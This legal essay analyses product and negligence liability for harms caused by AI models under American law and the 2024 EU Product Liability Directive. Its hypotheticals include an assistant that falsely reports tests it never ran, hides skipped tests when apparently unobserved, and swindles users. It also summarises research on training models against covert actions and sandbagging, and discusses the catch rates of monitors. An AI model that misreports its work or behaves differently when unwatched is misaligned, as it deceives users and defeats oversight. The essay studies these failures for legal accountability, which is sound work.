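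Random errors fit the doctrine less well. Even the best language models sometimes give wrong answers, so a wrong answer is not the kind of event that ordinarily results from a defect. An assistant emptying a customer's bank account and lying about it is closer to that kind of event, like the aircraft losing its wings.

### Ramakrishnan's behavioural malfunction

Ramakrishnan doubts that even egregious behaviour of this sort is a manufacturing defect, because the whole product line shares the model's disposition. The 2026 article proposes bringing a malfunction doctrine into negligence, where nobody has to classify the defect or decide whether a model is a product.

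In a negligence suit, the plaintiff must normally produce evidence of breach, meaning something the defendant carelessly did or failed to do. Without that evidence, a judge can end the case before a jury hears it. Under the proposal, a clear malfunction would be enough to get the case to a jury, which could find for the plaintiff without expert testimony about the developer's mistake. Ramakrishnan also mentions a stronger version, in which the developer loses unless it proves it took reasonable care.

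Courts could find that a model malfunctioned if it behaved much as a human would in committing a serious and harmful wrong, such as a crime or an intentional tort, or if it violated a clear safety expectation held by its user or by third parties. A chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide would meet both tests, as would one that agrees with a delusional user that relatives are plotting murder.

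Existing res ipsa law is a poor guide to such cases. The older version requires that the defendant had exclusive control of the harmful thing, but a careful developer controls its model as much as a careless one does. The newer version requires that accidents of that type ordinarily result from carelessness by people in the defendant's position, and few judges know enough about AI to decide whether they do.

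Expert witnesses may also be scarce. Many independent testers once worked for the leading developers, and Ramakrishnan supposes that many still hold a financial stake in those companies. The testers also depend on the developers for access to models.

Suppose an AI assistant has learned to make its work look finished, and falsely tells a homeowner that it has tested a new control program for a gas boiler. The boiler leaks and poisons the homeowner. A contractor who told the same lie would have committed a serious wrong, so the homeowner's case reaches the jury. The case is stronger if every copy of the assistant does this whenever a test is tedious, because the developer could have found the behavior by running the task a few dozen times. The developer has a better defense if the behavior never appeared in any reasonable test.

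A one-off failure is weaker evidence of carelessness, and how weak depends on how often careful developers' models fail in the same way. Suppose one developer in ten is careless, and all developers' models do equal numbers of tasks. Careless developers' models wrongly delete a user's files once in 1,000 tasks, and careful developers' models do so once in 10,000. In 100,000 tasks, careless developers' models will make about 10 wrongful deletions and careful developers' models about 9, so any given deletion is slightly more likely than not to come from a careless developer's model. If careful developers' models made the mistake once in 2,000 tasks, they would account for about 45 deletions instead of 9, and the chance that a given deletion came from a careless developer's model would fall to about 18 per cent.

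Under the safety-expectation test, the customer could get the case to a jury in both situations, because people clearly expect an assistant not to delete their files without being asked. The developer would then have to persuade jurors that no reasonable amount of care can prevent some errors.

One objection is that making claims easier to prove would bring fewer facts to light. Plaintiffs who must prove carelessness have to obtain internal documents, which can embarrass companies and alert regulators. Ramakrishnan replies that it is wrong to make someone with a good claim pay for an investigation that benefits everyone else. Lawyers would still have reason to investigate, because evidence of bad conduct can raise the damages. For example, the estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI rushed its chatbot to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers.

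Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, makes a deeper objection to negligence. He argues that some behaviour emerges in ways that current science can't predict or prevent, so a court can't name a reasonable precaution that the developer omitted. If that is right, a developer could rebut the inference of carelessness when the model's goal was most surprising. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model despite a substantial remaining risk can itself be careless. This is sound in principle, but jurors would have to decide that a product many people use should have stayed off the market, and judges sometimes dismiss such claims before they reach a jury.

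Ramakrishnan's case for negligence over strict liability also depends on bankruptcy, since a company can't pay out more than it owns. In one of the article's examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2 per cent risk of causing $200 billion of harm. It can choose one of three safety regimes:

| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Developer's expected loss if always liable |
|---|---|---|---|
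| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million |

Under strict liability, moving from the basic to the advanced regime costs the developer $40 million and saves it $25 million, so a developer that considers only its own finances stays with the basic one, even though the move would spare the public $1 billion of expected harm. Under negligence, the developer might also escape liability by moving. If a jury would certainly find the basic regime negligent and certainly find the advanced one not negligent, the move saves the developer $50 million, which exceeds the $40 million cost.

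A malfunction doctrine reduces that advantage. If c is the probability that a jury clears the developer with the advanced regime, the saving in millions is 25 + 25c, which exceeds the $40 million cost only when c is above 0.6. Ramakrishnan expects that a developer would have little chance of escaping liability after a catastrophic malfunction. The comprehensive regime isn't worth its cost to the developer under either rule, because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and can save at most $25 million. Ramakrishnan accepts that tort law can't give adequate incentives against harm on this scale and calls for regulation before release.

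The doctrine would also leave some victims with no claim, because negligence law seldom covers purely financial or emotional harm. Even if a model clearly malfunctioned by swindling its user, its developer might not have owed the user a duty of care. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes extending the duty to such losses when a model's conduct closely resembles a serious human wrong such as fraud.

### The European test of safety

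European product liability doesn't depend on carelessness. The member states have followed a common directive since 1985. Its replacement, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which would have left a product launched on that day under neither directive. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

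A directive binds governments, which must write this one into national law by 9 December 2026. If a government misses the deadline, an injured person can't sue a private company under the Directive itself. The existing national statute still applies, though judges must interpret it in line with the Directive as far as they can. Models launched before the deadline remain under the 1985 rules unless a later update substantially changes them.

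A product is defective under the Directive if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect", or the safety that the law requires. Courts consider all the circumstances, including the product's design, instructions and foreseeable use, but no separate rule applies to design defects. The claimant need not show that the product departed from the maker's plan, and the text does not require proof of a safer alternative.

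Under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), software counts as a product even when the customer only reaches it over the internet, so the dispute about whether an AI model is a product hardly arises. This explanation is in the recitals, introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation but do not bind by themselves.

The standard is what the public at large is entitled to expect, and a warning alone does not make a defective product safe. A developer therefore couldn't lower the standard with a disclaimer, though it might under Geistfeld's proposal to rely on consumer expectations.

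Courts must also consider whether a product can keep learning after launch. According to the recitals, a maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". That sentence follows a discussion of products that learn after sale. Most deployed models have fixed weights and would have acquired a misaligned goal before launch. But the legislators' reason, that the public may legitimately expect software makers to design against hazardous behaviour, applies to both cases.

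It is easier to hold a maker liable under the Directive than under the Restatement for faults that arise after launch, like the Claude bugs of 2025. The Directive has a defence for defects that arise after launch, but a maker can't use it when the cause is software, an update or a related service within the maker's control.

Courts also consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" has failed to do so. The legislators give a smoke alarm as an example, and a content filter sold separately might also qualify. Something like Geistfeld's perfection tax could therefore arise in Europe, although a court would weigh the filter's failure alongside the other factors.

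### When European courts presume a defect

The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, the court can require the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the maker fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of harm, or if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.

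The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle. The rule is close to the American malfunction doctrine, except that an American jury may infer a defect, while a European court must presume one until the maker rebuts the presumption.

A further presumption applies when a case is excessively difficult for the claimant to prove, particularly because it is technically complex. The claimant then only needs to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The legislators gave machine learning as an example of complexity, and a claimant wouldn't have to explain how the AI system's characteristics make the link hard to prove.

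The homeowner with the leaking boiler could therefore ask for the developer's test records and run the same task repeatedly. If the assistant kept hiding skipped tests, a defect would be likely, so the presumption should apply. Someone whose files an agent deleted in a single bad run has less evidence. That person could call the deletion an obvious malfunction, and the developer could reply that the error was so rare that the public is not entitled to expect better. The Directive does not set an acceptable error rate, so the courts will have to decide on one.

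Under the Directive, people can claim only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, except property used exclusively for work and data used for work. A person could claim for the resulting loss if an agent erased their family photographs, but a company could not if the agent erased its customer records.

### Defects that science could not detect

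Under the development-risk defence, a maker escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced accessible scientific and technical knowledge, regardless of what the company itself knew. This standard also covers the period when the product is under the maker's control, so a developer that still hosts a model probably can't rely on what researchers knew at launch once better tests exist.

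Member states may depart from the defence. A state that already denies it can keep doing so by notifying the European Commission by 9 December 2026. Others can remove it for specific categories of product if the measure is proportionate and serves the public interest. A state could do this for some AI systems, and people harmed by the same misaligned goal might then receive compensation in one country but not in a neighbouring one.

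The defence will probably depend on how a court describes the defect. A developer would say that the defect was this model's particular goal, which stayed dormant in every test and could not have been discovered. The claimant would say that the defect was the model's tendency to pursue goals its developer didn't choose, which is a known risk.

An English judge faced a similar choice in 2001, when people infected with hepatitis C through blood transfusions sued under the law that implemented the 1985 directive. Doctors knew that some blood carried the virus, but for a time they could not detect it in a particular bag. Mr Justice Burton held that the defence is unavailable once the risk is known, even if the maker can't detect the defect in an individual unit. On that reasoning, the defence would give AI developers little protection. A developer could still argue that its case is different,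 because the blood service knew that some of its bags were infected, while a developer with one model may not know whether that model has a hidden goal.

Burton also set aside the labels "manufacturing" and "design", but he sorted products into standard and non-standard ones, which is close to the same distinction. German courts have kept the labels. In 1995 the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), Germany's highest civil court, held in a case about an exploding mineral-water bottle that the development-risk defence covers design defects but not manufacturing defects.

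A developer sued in Germany would therefore want the court to call its model's misaligned goal a design defect. The new Directive doesn't limit the defence to design defects, and the Court of Justice of the European Union may have to decide whether German courts can keep their reading.

### Pacemakers and copies of a model

A 2015 ruling by that court does more than the presumptions to help people who can't prove a fault in their own unit. Around 2000, surgeons in Germany fitted two patients with the same type of pacemaker. Five years later the manufacturer issued an urgent safety warning, and surgeons replaced both devices. The patients' insurer sued the importer, which later became part of Boston Scientific. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-503/13, Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH*, the insurer had expert evidence that the risk of premature failure was 17 to 20 times the normal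 level. The company answered that nobody had checked whether these two pacemakers were faulty.

The court held that patients are entitled to expect particularly high safety from such devices, because of what the devices do and how vulnerable the patients are. If products in one group or production series have a potential defect, a court may classify all of them as defective without proof that the particular product has the defect. The company also had to pay for the replacement operations. In a companion case about implanted defibrillators, the manufacturer had recommended only turning off a magnetic switch, and the court left it to German judges to decide whether that was enough.

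Sanchez-Graells objects in *Don't skip a beat* that under this reasoning the threshold for liability falls as the possible harm rises. Makers may pass the extra cost on to patients and price out poorer ones.

The ruling covers many devices that would not have failed early. Suppose 1 in 1,000 ordinary pacemakers fails early, compared with 20 in 1,000 of the suspect type. Then 980 of every 1,000 patients with the suspect type have a device that would have worked properly, yet a court may treat all 1,000 devices as defective.

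The rule is less necessary for copies of an AI model when the problem is a shared disposition. Pacemakers from one series can differ, so it was hard to know whether a particular patient's device had the fault. Copies of a model have the same weights, so if experts prove that one copy hides failed tests when it appears to be unobserved, they have proved it for every copy that runs with the same settings and instructions.

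The ruling would help victims of random failures more. Suppose a hospital assistant recommends a dangerous dose in 20 sessions out of 1,000, while comparable systems do so in 1. For pacemakers, 20 in 1,000 would be the share of faulty units, but every copy of the assistant has the same 2 per cent chance of failing each time somebody uses it. Under the ruling's reasoning, every copy is defective, including those that have given only good advice so far, and an injured patient need not show that anything unusual happened in the session that caused the harm.

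The patient must still link the injury to the defect. If the failure rate is r times the normal rate, the excess makes up (r − 1)/r of the failures. That is 95 per cent at 20 times the normal rate but only half at twice the normal rate. The Directive also requires a court to presume the link once it has found a defect and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.

The rule may not extend to everyday chatbots. West (2015), in *Defective Products*, reads the ruling as limited to products that vulnerable people use and that have an abnormally high potential for damage. Germany's highest civil court (BGH) relied on the same considerations when it applied the ruling to the pacemakers in June 2015 (*Produkthaftung im Bereich der Medizintechnik*, 2015). The 2024 recitals allow courts to find a product defective if it belongs to the same series as one "already proven to be defective", but they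 tie this to products with an especially high risk, such as life-sustaining devices. That description would cover a model that controls an insulin pump but not one that drafts emails.

The old categories still matter when the rule doesn't apply. In a later German case, a woman sued after the ceramic insert in her hip implant broke. The appeal court accepted that a suspect series can be enough to show a defect in certain medical products, but held that she couldn't rely on one to avoid proving a manufacturing or design defect.

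Defining a series of models would also be hard. A finding about one training run may not apply to the next, as Schreiber and Goldstein's results with different random seeds suggest. The right to replacement costs would be worth little to most software users, who need an update instead of an operation.

### Judging the whole system

The legal scholars Geistfeld, Gerhard Wagner and Ruth Janal have each gone further, suggesting that an autonomous system's overall failure rate should be the main test of whether it is defective. Earlier law would look at the individual accident. A self-driving car, for example, may crash in a situation that an attentive human would have handled easily and still crash less often than humans overall. If courts compared every crash with what a good driver would have done, they could find a defect in cars that prevent many injuries.

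Suppose human drivers cause 100 serious injuries and a fleet of automated cars causes 40 over the same distance. The fleet passes a test based on the human average, so the 40 injured people get nothing from product liability. That result is hard on them, because the benefit went to the 60 people who avoided injury. If the test used the safest competitor instead, and a rival fleet caused 30 injuries, every system except the safest might be defective. The Directive partly rules out that result, because the existence of a better product does not by itself prove a defect.

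Averages also suit random failures better than shared ones. Suppose 10 of the 40 injuries happened because the cars' software fails to recognise the stop sign on a school bus. The fleet still has a better average than human drivers, but every car has this fault, and engineers may be able to fix it.

Australia's product liability law largely follows the 1985 European directive. In *The Applicability of Product Liability to Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Nguyen (2026) argues that Australia should rebuild its test of defectiveness to capture the distinctive defects of AI systems, and notes that an AI system may develop implicit sub-objectives that differ from its intended purpose.

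A test for such objectives would have to measure failures separately in each kind of situation, since an overall average can hide them. European judges could apply such a test under the existing wording, which tells them to consider all the circumstances. They could accept a low rate of scattered errors and still find a defect when every copy fails under the same conditions.

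## What a reasonable alternative design means for a learned disposition

In much of the United States, someone who brings a design claim has to describe a safer product, though a European claimant can win without doing so. Describing one is easy enough when the product is a loader without outriggers. It is harder when the danger is a goal that a model acquired in training, because no engineer specified that goal in a drawing that the claimant could correct.

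### Section 2(b) and its exception

Section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third), which InDret reprints, requires the plaintiff to prove a reasonable alternative design. The design may be one that the seller or an earlier company in the chain of distribution could have adopted. A firm that sells a tutoring app built on another company's model may therefore face claims about how that company trained the model.

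An expert can describe the safer product, so the plaintiff doesn't have to build it. Jurors then compare the two versions on factors such as production cost, durability, ease of repair, appearance and how much choice buyers have.

States differ on whether a plaintiff must always offer a reasonable alternative design. Catherine Sharkey (2024) writes in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that courts have not widely adopted the Restatement's demanding version of this requirement, although most use some kind of risk-utility test. Other scholars say the requirement is the rule in most ordinary design cases. Connecticut's highest court has refused to require an alternative design in every case. It reasoned that plaintiffs would have to hire experts even when a jury could infer the defect from the circumstances, and that a product can be unreasonably dangerous even if nobody could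 make a safer one.

The Restatement leaves room for a narrow exception when a design is "manifestly unreasonable", meaning very dangerous and of little use to anyone. Its example is a novelty cigar that explodes and burns the smoker's face. A cigar that didn't explode would be safer, but it wouldn't work as the joke the buyer wanted.

Toke (1996), in *Categorical Liability for Manifestly Unreasonable Designs*, argues for deleting the exception for manifestly unreasonable designs, which the American Law Institute adopted in 1994 as an amendment proposed by a plaintiffs' lawyer. Toke feared that lawyers would use it against cigarettes, handguns and above-ground swimming pools, and thought judges were poorly placed to decide whether society should have such products. By Toke's count, American courts had accepted a claim against a whole category of product only three times, and legislatures had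 overridden all three decisions. The published comments to the Restatement take a similar view of alcohol, firearms and pools. A general-purpose AI model is probably too useful to fall within the exception, but an app whose only purpose was to dare teenagers to attempt dangerous stunts might qualify.

California doesn't require the plaintiff to offer an alternative design. Under the state's jury instruction 1204, whose 2026 text Ramakrishnan reproduces, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant made or sold the product, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The jury must then find for the plaintiff unless the maker proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. As in Barker, jurors weigh the gravity and likelihood of the harm against the cost and disadvantages of a safer design, and consider whether that design was feasible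 at the time of manufacture.

Tobriner put the burden on the maker because the feasibility and cost of other designs are technical matters "peculiarly within the knowledge of the manufacturer". That reason applies at least as strongly to AI, because the developer has the training records, abandoned versions and test results, while the customer has only the chat interface.

Tobriner also recalled that an alternative design can prevent one accident and cause others. In an earlier California case, a car exploded in a collision, and the passenger blamed the position of the fuel tank. The jury had to consider whether moving the tank would have made other, more common crashes worse. Retraining a model carries the same risk, because a change that removes one bad habit can introduce another.

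### Ramakrishnan's objection and Sharkey's reply

Ramakrishnan thinks that talk of an "alternative design" can mislead jurors about a trained model. Pretraining is an automated search by trial and error, so developers discover the weights rather than design them. Suppose a model's system prompt was faultless, but the developer tested the model too little and released it with a dangerous tendency that nobody had noticed. The injured person's real complaint is about the testing, but jurors told to weigh the cost and disadvantages of an alternative design may look for a design that never existed. An instruction on negligence would direct them to ask how much testing a careful developer would have done.

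In some of Ramakrishnan's examples, nothing is wrong with the model. Employees who review suspicious activity overlook a customer who is misusing it, or a developer gives a powerful unreleased model to a company that plainly lacks the competence to use it safely. In another example, a separate AI model monitors for misuse across all the developer's products and misses a cyberattack. Whether the victims have a product claim would then depend on whether the engineers connected the monitor in a way that makes it a component of something the developer sold.

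Many states let an injured person claim negligence as well. Ramakrishnan doubts that this solves the problem, because the same jurors hear the same evidence for both claims, and judges distrust verdicts that accept one claim and reject the other. In 1998 a California appeals court held that a jury could not find General Motors negligent in designing its Blazer and also find the Blazer free of defects.

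The law professor Bryan Choi made an earlier version of the objection, complaining that product liability treats an AI system as a discrete object and plays down the human work behind it. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, replied that product law does not prevent a jury from considering that work. Developers choose the training settings, clean the data and test the models, and a plaintiff can cite any of those choices to support a product claim. Ramakrishnan calls this "true enough" but expects the focus on a finished product to distort the weight jurors give to those choices.

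Sharkey's reply works well for complaints about a reward or a set of training data, because the plaintiff can say what should have been different without specifying any of the model's weights. The objection is strongest against complaints about testing, monitoring or the choice of customers, since those are not features of the product.

Even in Sharkey's cases, the alternative design is a training recipe, and the same recipe can produce different models, as Schreiber and Goldstein's runs with different random seeds showed. An expert may be able to testify only that a different recipe would probably have produced a safer model. That is usually enough in a civil case, provided the expert has more than one training run to rely on.

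### A different prompt

For the assistant that falsely told a homeowner it had tested a boiler program, the simplest alternative design is a new sentence in its system prompt, such as "List every test you did not run." Ramakrishnan accepts that the prompt is plausibly part of a model's design, and gives the example of a prompt that told a model to put great weight on pleasing the user. Removing that instruction would be an alternative design in the ordinary sense.

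An expert can try a new prompt in an afternoon by running the same tasks with the old prompt and the new one. Suppose the assistant hides that it skipped a test in 30 of 300 runs with the old prompt and in none of 300 with the new one. The expert can then be about 95 per cent confident that the new rate is below 1 per cent on similar tasks.

The assistant would be only slightly less useful, perhaps writing longer reports and paying too much attention to trivial tests. But a prompt doesn't change the weights, so the disposition remains. It may appear on a task unlike the ones the expert tried, or after a business customer replaces the prompt with its own. If the assistant hides skipped tests only when it appears to be unobserved, the expert's 300 runs may not reproduce that condition.

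### Different data or rewards

Retraining can change the disposition itself. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported an attempt to train models not to take what they called covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason from written rules against such conduct before acting. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent in o3, and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini.

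These results give a plaintiff very strong evidence that a developer can reduce a bad disposition through training. But some serious failures remained, and the training also made the models remark more often in their reasoning that they might be under test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. The researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models behaving well when they recognise a test. Anyone who proposed this training as a safer design would have to admit that it might reduce covert actions less in a customer's home than in the laboratory.

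OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, five months before the report, so someone injured by the April version would also need evidence that the training was feasible in April.

Leaving material out of the training data can take away a skill. Suppose a developer removed cyberattack material from a model's training data to limit misuse, and this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90 to 81 per cent. A company hacked with the help of another developer's model could then argue that a developer can filter its data and still sell a strong product.

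The company would have more trouble showing that the filter would have made enough difference. The filtered model would keep nine-tenths of the original score. The filter would also make the model less useful to defenders, because security engineers use the same skills to find holes in their own systems. It would limit what the model can do for an attacker but would not change any tendency to deceive its user, so it would not have helped the homeowner.

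### An earlier or rival model

Nobody needs an expert to prove that an existing model was feasible. The clearest example is the previous version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI brought back when it withdrew the flattering version. Using the older model means giving up whatever the newer one does better. That may be very little for two versions released a few weeks apart, but for models a generation apart it may be most of the reason people bought the new one.

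AI developers will probably borrow an argument from Lull, the maker of Barker's loader. Lull's expert conceded that a competitor offered optional outriggers on a loader that lifted to 40 feet, eight feet higher than Lull's. But the expert testified that outriggers would have given Lull's machine the capability of a crane, which was a different product for different ground. A developer could likewise argue that an older or heavily restricted model is a different product.

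The argument is harder to make about general-purpose models, which are sold as one product for many different tasks. A court could start with the task at hand. If an older model could have written the boiler program and reported its tests honestly, it was a real alternative for this homeowner. The jury would still have to weigh what other customers would lose by using the older model, such as better translation or mathematics.

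Changing the model replaces the disposition along with everything else, and the replacement may have bad dispositions of its own. The useful evidence is therefore how often each model misbehaves on the same task.

### Safeguards around the same model

A safeguard leaves the disposition in place and blocks some of its effects. The brake override that experts proposed in the Camry case, for example, would have stopped the car without correcting the code. For the boiler, the developer could have added a simple program that compares the assistant's report with the log of commands it ran. Such a check would seldom raise a false alarm because the log shows whether the test was run. An expert could show that the check was feasible by running old sessions through it and counting the false reports it catches.

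Safeguards that have to judge a model's conduct are more disruptive. Suppose one session in 10,000 contains a dangerous act, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of those while wrongly stopping 1 per cent of harmless sessions. In a million sessions it would catch 90 of the 100 dangerous acts and stop about 10,000 harmless sessions, or about 111 for each catch. Customers might accept that rate for an assistant that controls bank accounts, but they would turn the monitor off in one that drafts emails.

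Ramakrishnan points out that automatic monitoring often works together with human review, and that the right amount of each depends on the other. A design claim covers only the automatic monitoring. The developer could respond that its software correctly flagged the session but an employee ignored the flag. That would defeat the design claim but give the victim a good negligence claim.

### More testing, or no release

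Testing prevents harm only if someone acts on the results, so a plaintiff who says that the developer should have tested more has to show that the tests would have revealed the trait and that the developer would then have retrained the model, added a safeguard or not released it. Judges sometimes ease this burden in negligence cases. Ramakrishnan cites a ruling by the federal judge Guido Calabresi that lets a jury infer causation when conduct is wrongful because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens.

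Testing can still provide evidence in a design claim. Sharkey quotes a court that required a manufacturer to test its product and design adequately, as part of finding out whether the risks outweigh the benefits. But the alternative design is the product the developer should have sold after the tests, so it is still one of the other alternatives.

Never releasing the model would prevent all its harm, but customers would lose all its usefulness. Requiring that would mean judging the whole product category, which the Restatement leaves mostly to legislatures. Delaying release is less drastic, because customers lose only some months of a better model. But a delay is a decision about when to sell, not a different version of the product, so it fits negligence better than section 2(b). In California the maker must prove that benefits outweigh risks even if nobody proposes an alternative, so a jury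 there could in principle find a model defective when the only safer option was not to sell it.

### A risk-utility calculation

The dollar figures here are invented. Suppose a coding assistant is worth $10.00 a session to the average user, and one session in 100,000 ends in a loss of $200,000. The expected harm is $2.00 per session. Retraining would reduce the risk to one session in 400,000, or $0.50 of expected harm, but it would also make the assistant slower and more hesitant. If C is the lost usefulness per session, the retrained model is better on balance when

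C < $2.00 − $0.50 = $1.50.

| Version | Usefulness | Expected harm | Net benefit per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| As sold | $10.00 | $2.00 | $8.00 |
| Retrained, with $0.60 of lost usefulness | $9.40 | $0.50 | $8.90 |
| Retrained, with $1.80 of lost usefulness | $8.20 | $0.50 | $7.70 |

If the lost usefulness is $0.60, leaving out the retraining makes the public $0.90 worse off per session, and a jury that applies the risk-utility test should find a design defect. If it is $1.80, the retraining would make the public $0.30 worse off, and the product is not defective on this comparison, even though the disposition and the harm it causes are the same.

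Jurors reach these results only if they compare the assistant with its alternative. If they weigh its total benefits against its total risks, the $10.00 in benefits easily exceeds the $2.00 in risks, and the assistant passes even when the safer version is cheap. A footnote in the New Jersey Courts' model jury charge reports the Restatement's criticism that an older list of seven factors, which New Jersey's Supreme Court had relied on, did not focus the jury precisely on the product and the proposed alternative. California's instruction has some of the same problem, because jurors weigh the design's benefits against its risks and treat the alternative as one of several considerations.

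The burden of proof can also decide the case. Suppose the experts agree only that C is between $0.60 and $1.80, and the jurors think it equally likely to be above or below $1.50. Under section 2(b) the plaintiff loses because they have not proved that the alternative was reasonable. If a California jury made the same comparison, the maker would lose, because the burden there is on the maker.

An error in measuring the harm can also change the result. If retraining reduced the expected harm only from $2.00 to $1.50 in real use, because the model behaved better in tests than with customers, the saving would be $0.50, and even the version that gives up $0.60 of usefulness would fail. To pass, that version has to remove at least 30 per cent of the harm. Covert actions in o3 fell by about 97 per cent in tests. If real harm fell in proportion to covert actions, the version would still pass with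 only a third of that improvement carried over to ordinary use.

The people who lose usefulness under a safer design are often not the people it protects. Ramakrishnan gives the example of fine-tuning an openly downloadable model so that nobody can use it to start a pandemic, which would also limit legitimate biological research. The risk-utility test gives strangers' gains and losses the same weight as customers', but the consumer expectations test may not. In 1998 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by people hurt when a third party turned fertilizer into a bomb, because they could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. Ramakrishnan worries that this focus on the ordinary user's expectations can also influence how the risk-utility test is applied.

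### If no developer knew how to train the trait away

Suppose every developer knew that its assistants sometimes hid that they had skipped tests, and none had found a way to train this out. The European development-risk defence would not help a developer, because it depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect. Liability under American design law depends more on whether anyone could have prevented the defect.

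Under section 2(b), retraining would not be an available alternative, but the homeowner could still propose the log check, a different prompt or an older model. A developer that wants to rely on scientific ignorance therefore has to show both that the disposition could not be removed and that no reasonable measure would have contained its effects.

The New Jersey jury charge calls this the state-of-the-art defence and instructs jurors that, if proven, it "ends the case". If the defence fails because a safer design was technically possible, jurors still have to decide whether that design was reasonable in the circumstances and whether leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. A method that had worked once on a small research model might count as technically possible but not as reasonable.

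An industry's normal practice is only partial evidence of what it could do. Lull argued that its loader did not need a "park" position because no transmission made for that type of vehicle had one. The lack of such transmissions may show that the part was hard to make, or only that nobody had asked for it. If no developer compared its assistant's reports with the logs, that would more likely be because nobody had bothered than because the comparison was hard.

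California gives the developer less protection. Jurors there may use hindsight, so a danger that became clear only after the sale can still count against a design. Under instruction 1204, however, they consider whether a safer design was feasible when the developer made the model. If none was, that helps the developer, but it must still prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The coding assistant in the calculation would pass, at $10.00 against $2.00, but a companion chatbot that benefited its users less and hurt more of them might not.

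The time of manufacture is hard to determine for a model that the developer hosts and keeps updating. If each update counts as a new product, a remedy researchers published in September would have been feasible for the October version. Sharkey adds that a seller's duties continue after the sale. Under section 10 of the Restatement, a seller that knows or should know that a product poses a substantial risk may have to warn people who already have it.

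Sometimes the trait itself is unknown. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), an electrician who had worked near asbestos from 1941 to 1976 sued its makers over his lung disease. The makers wanted to prove that nobody at the time could have known of the danger. The Supreme Court of California allowed such evidence in claims about missing warnings, because without it a maker would become the "virtual insurer" of its product's safe use. The ruling did not extend to design claims.

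A developer in California could therefore defeat a warning claim by proving that no available test would have revealed its model's hidden goal, but the same proof would not automatically defeat a design claim. Developers are more exposed to a warning claim when they know about a trait but cannot remove it. They cannot stop the assistant from sometimes reporting tests it has not run, but they can warn customers about it.

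AI developers may ask for the exemption from strict liability for design that the Supreme Court of California gave makers of prescription drugs in 1988. As the court recalled in Anderson's case, it granted the exemption partly because companies would hesitate to develop better products if later scientific advances could increase their liability. AI developers can make the same argument. But, as Sharkey describes, a drug maker has to complete three phases of clinical trials and submit the evidence to the Food and Drug Administration before it sells a drug. American law requires nothing comparable of AI developers.

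A defence based on ignorance also gives companies a reason not to look for remedies. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models. Research on alternative designs is especially risky for them, because an experiment comparing two versions of a model gives the plaintiff evidence. In California, jurors in a strict liability case may hear about a design change the maker introduced after the accident, while federal courts generally exclude such evidence unless the maker disputes that the change was feasible. Publishing a successful method, as OpenAI did in September 2025, also makes it harder for competitors to tell a jury that nobody knew how to fix the problem.

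## Testing whether another model would have avoided the harm

A plaintiff who can describe a safer design must also show that it would probably have prevented the injury. In a civil case, "probably" means a greater than 50% chance. If the lumber would have hit Barker even if the loader had outriggers, the lack of outriggers did not cause his injury.

A language model's session consists mostly of text, so it is easier to repeat than Barker's accident, which nobody could rerun with the same operator and slope but a different loader. If the developer kept a log, an expert can restore the session to a point before the harm, let the model continue, and do this 1,000 times. The expert can then repeat the test with another model, prompt or safeguard and count how often the harm recurs. The reruns must use a simulation of the customer's files, bank or boiler so that they don't hurt anyone.

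### What two failure rates can prove

Let p0 be the rate at which the actual model fails and p1 the rate for the alternative. Imagine a large number of occasions, each with its own task and its own luck, and suppose we knew what both models would do on every one. Both would fail on a share a of the occasions, only the actual model on a share b, and only the alternative on a share c. Then

p0 = a + b and p1 = a + c.

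The injury happened on an occasion when the actual model failed, so the chance that the alternative would have avoided it is b/p0. Subtracting one equation from the other gives b = p0 − p1 + c, and therefore

chance of avoiding the harm = (p0 − p1 + c)/p0 ≥ (p0 − p1)/p0.

Tests measure p0 and p1 but not c, so the two rates alone show only that the chance that the alternative would have avoided the harm is at least (p0 − p1)/p0. The chance is exactly that if c is zero, meaning that the alternative never fails where the actual model would not. With r for p0/p1, this minimum is the same (r − 1)/r that linked the hospital assistant's bad advice to its defect, and it exceeds one half only when p0 is more than twice p1. If the actual model fails on 10 per cent of occasions and the alternative on 4 per cent, the chance is at least 60 per cent. If the alternative fails on 6 per cent, the minimum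 is only 40 per cent.

An alternative model's success rate alone does not show that it is a safer design. Because the two models draw their random tokens separately, an alternative that fails 6 per cent of the time on this task would have avoided the harm 94 per cent of the time. But the original model would also have avoided it 90 per cent of the time on another try, so a plaintiff relying on the success rate alone could win by proposing the same product that caused the injury. The formula correctly gives zero when the two models fail equally often, because another try with an equally unreliable model is not a safer design.

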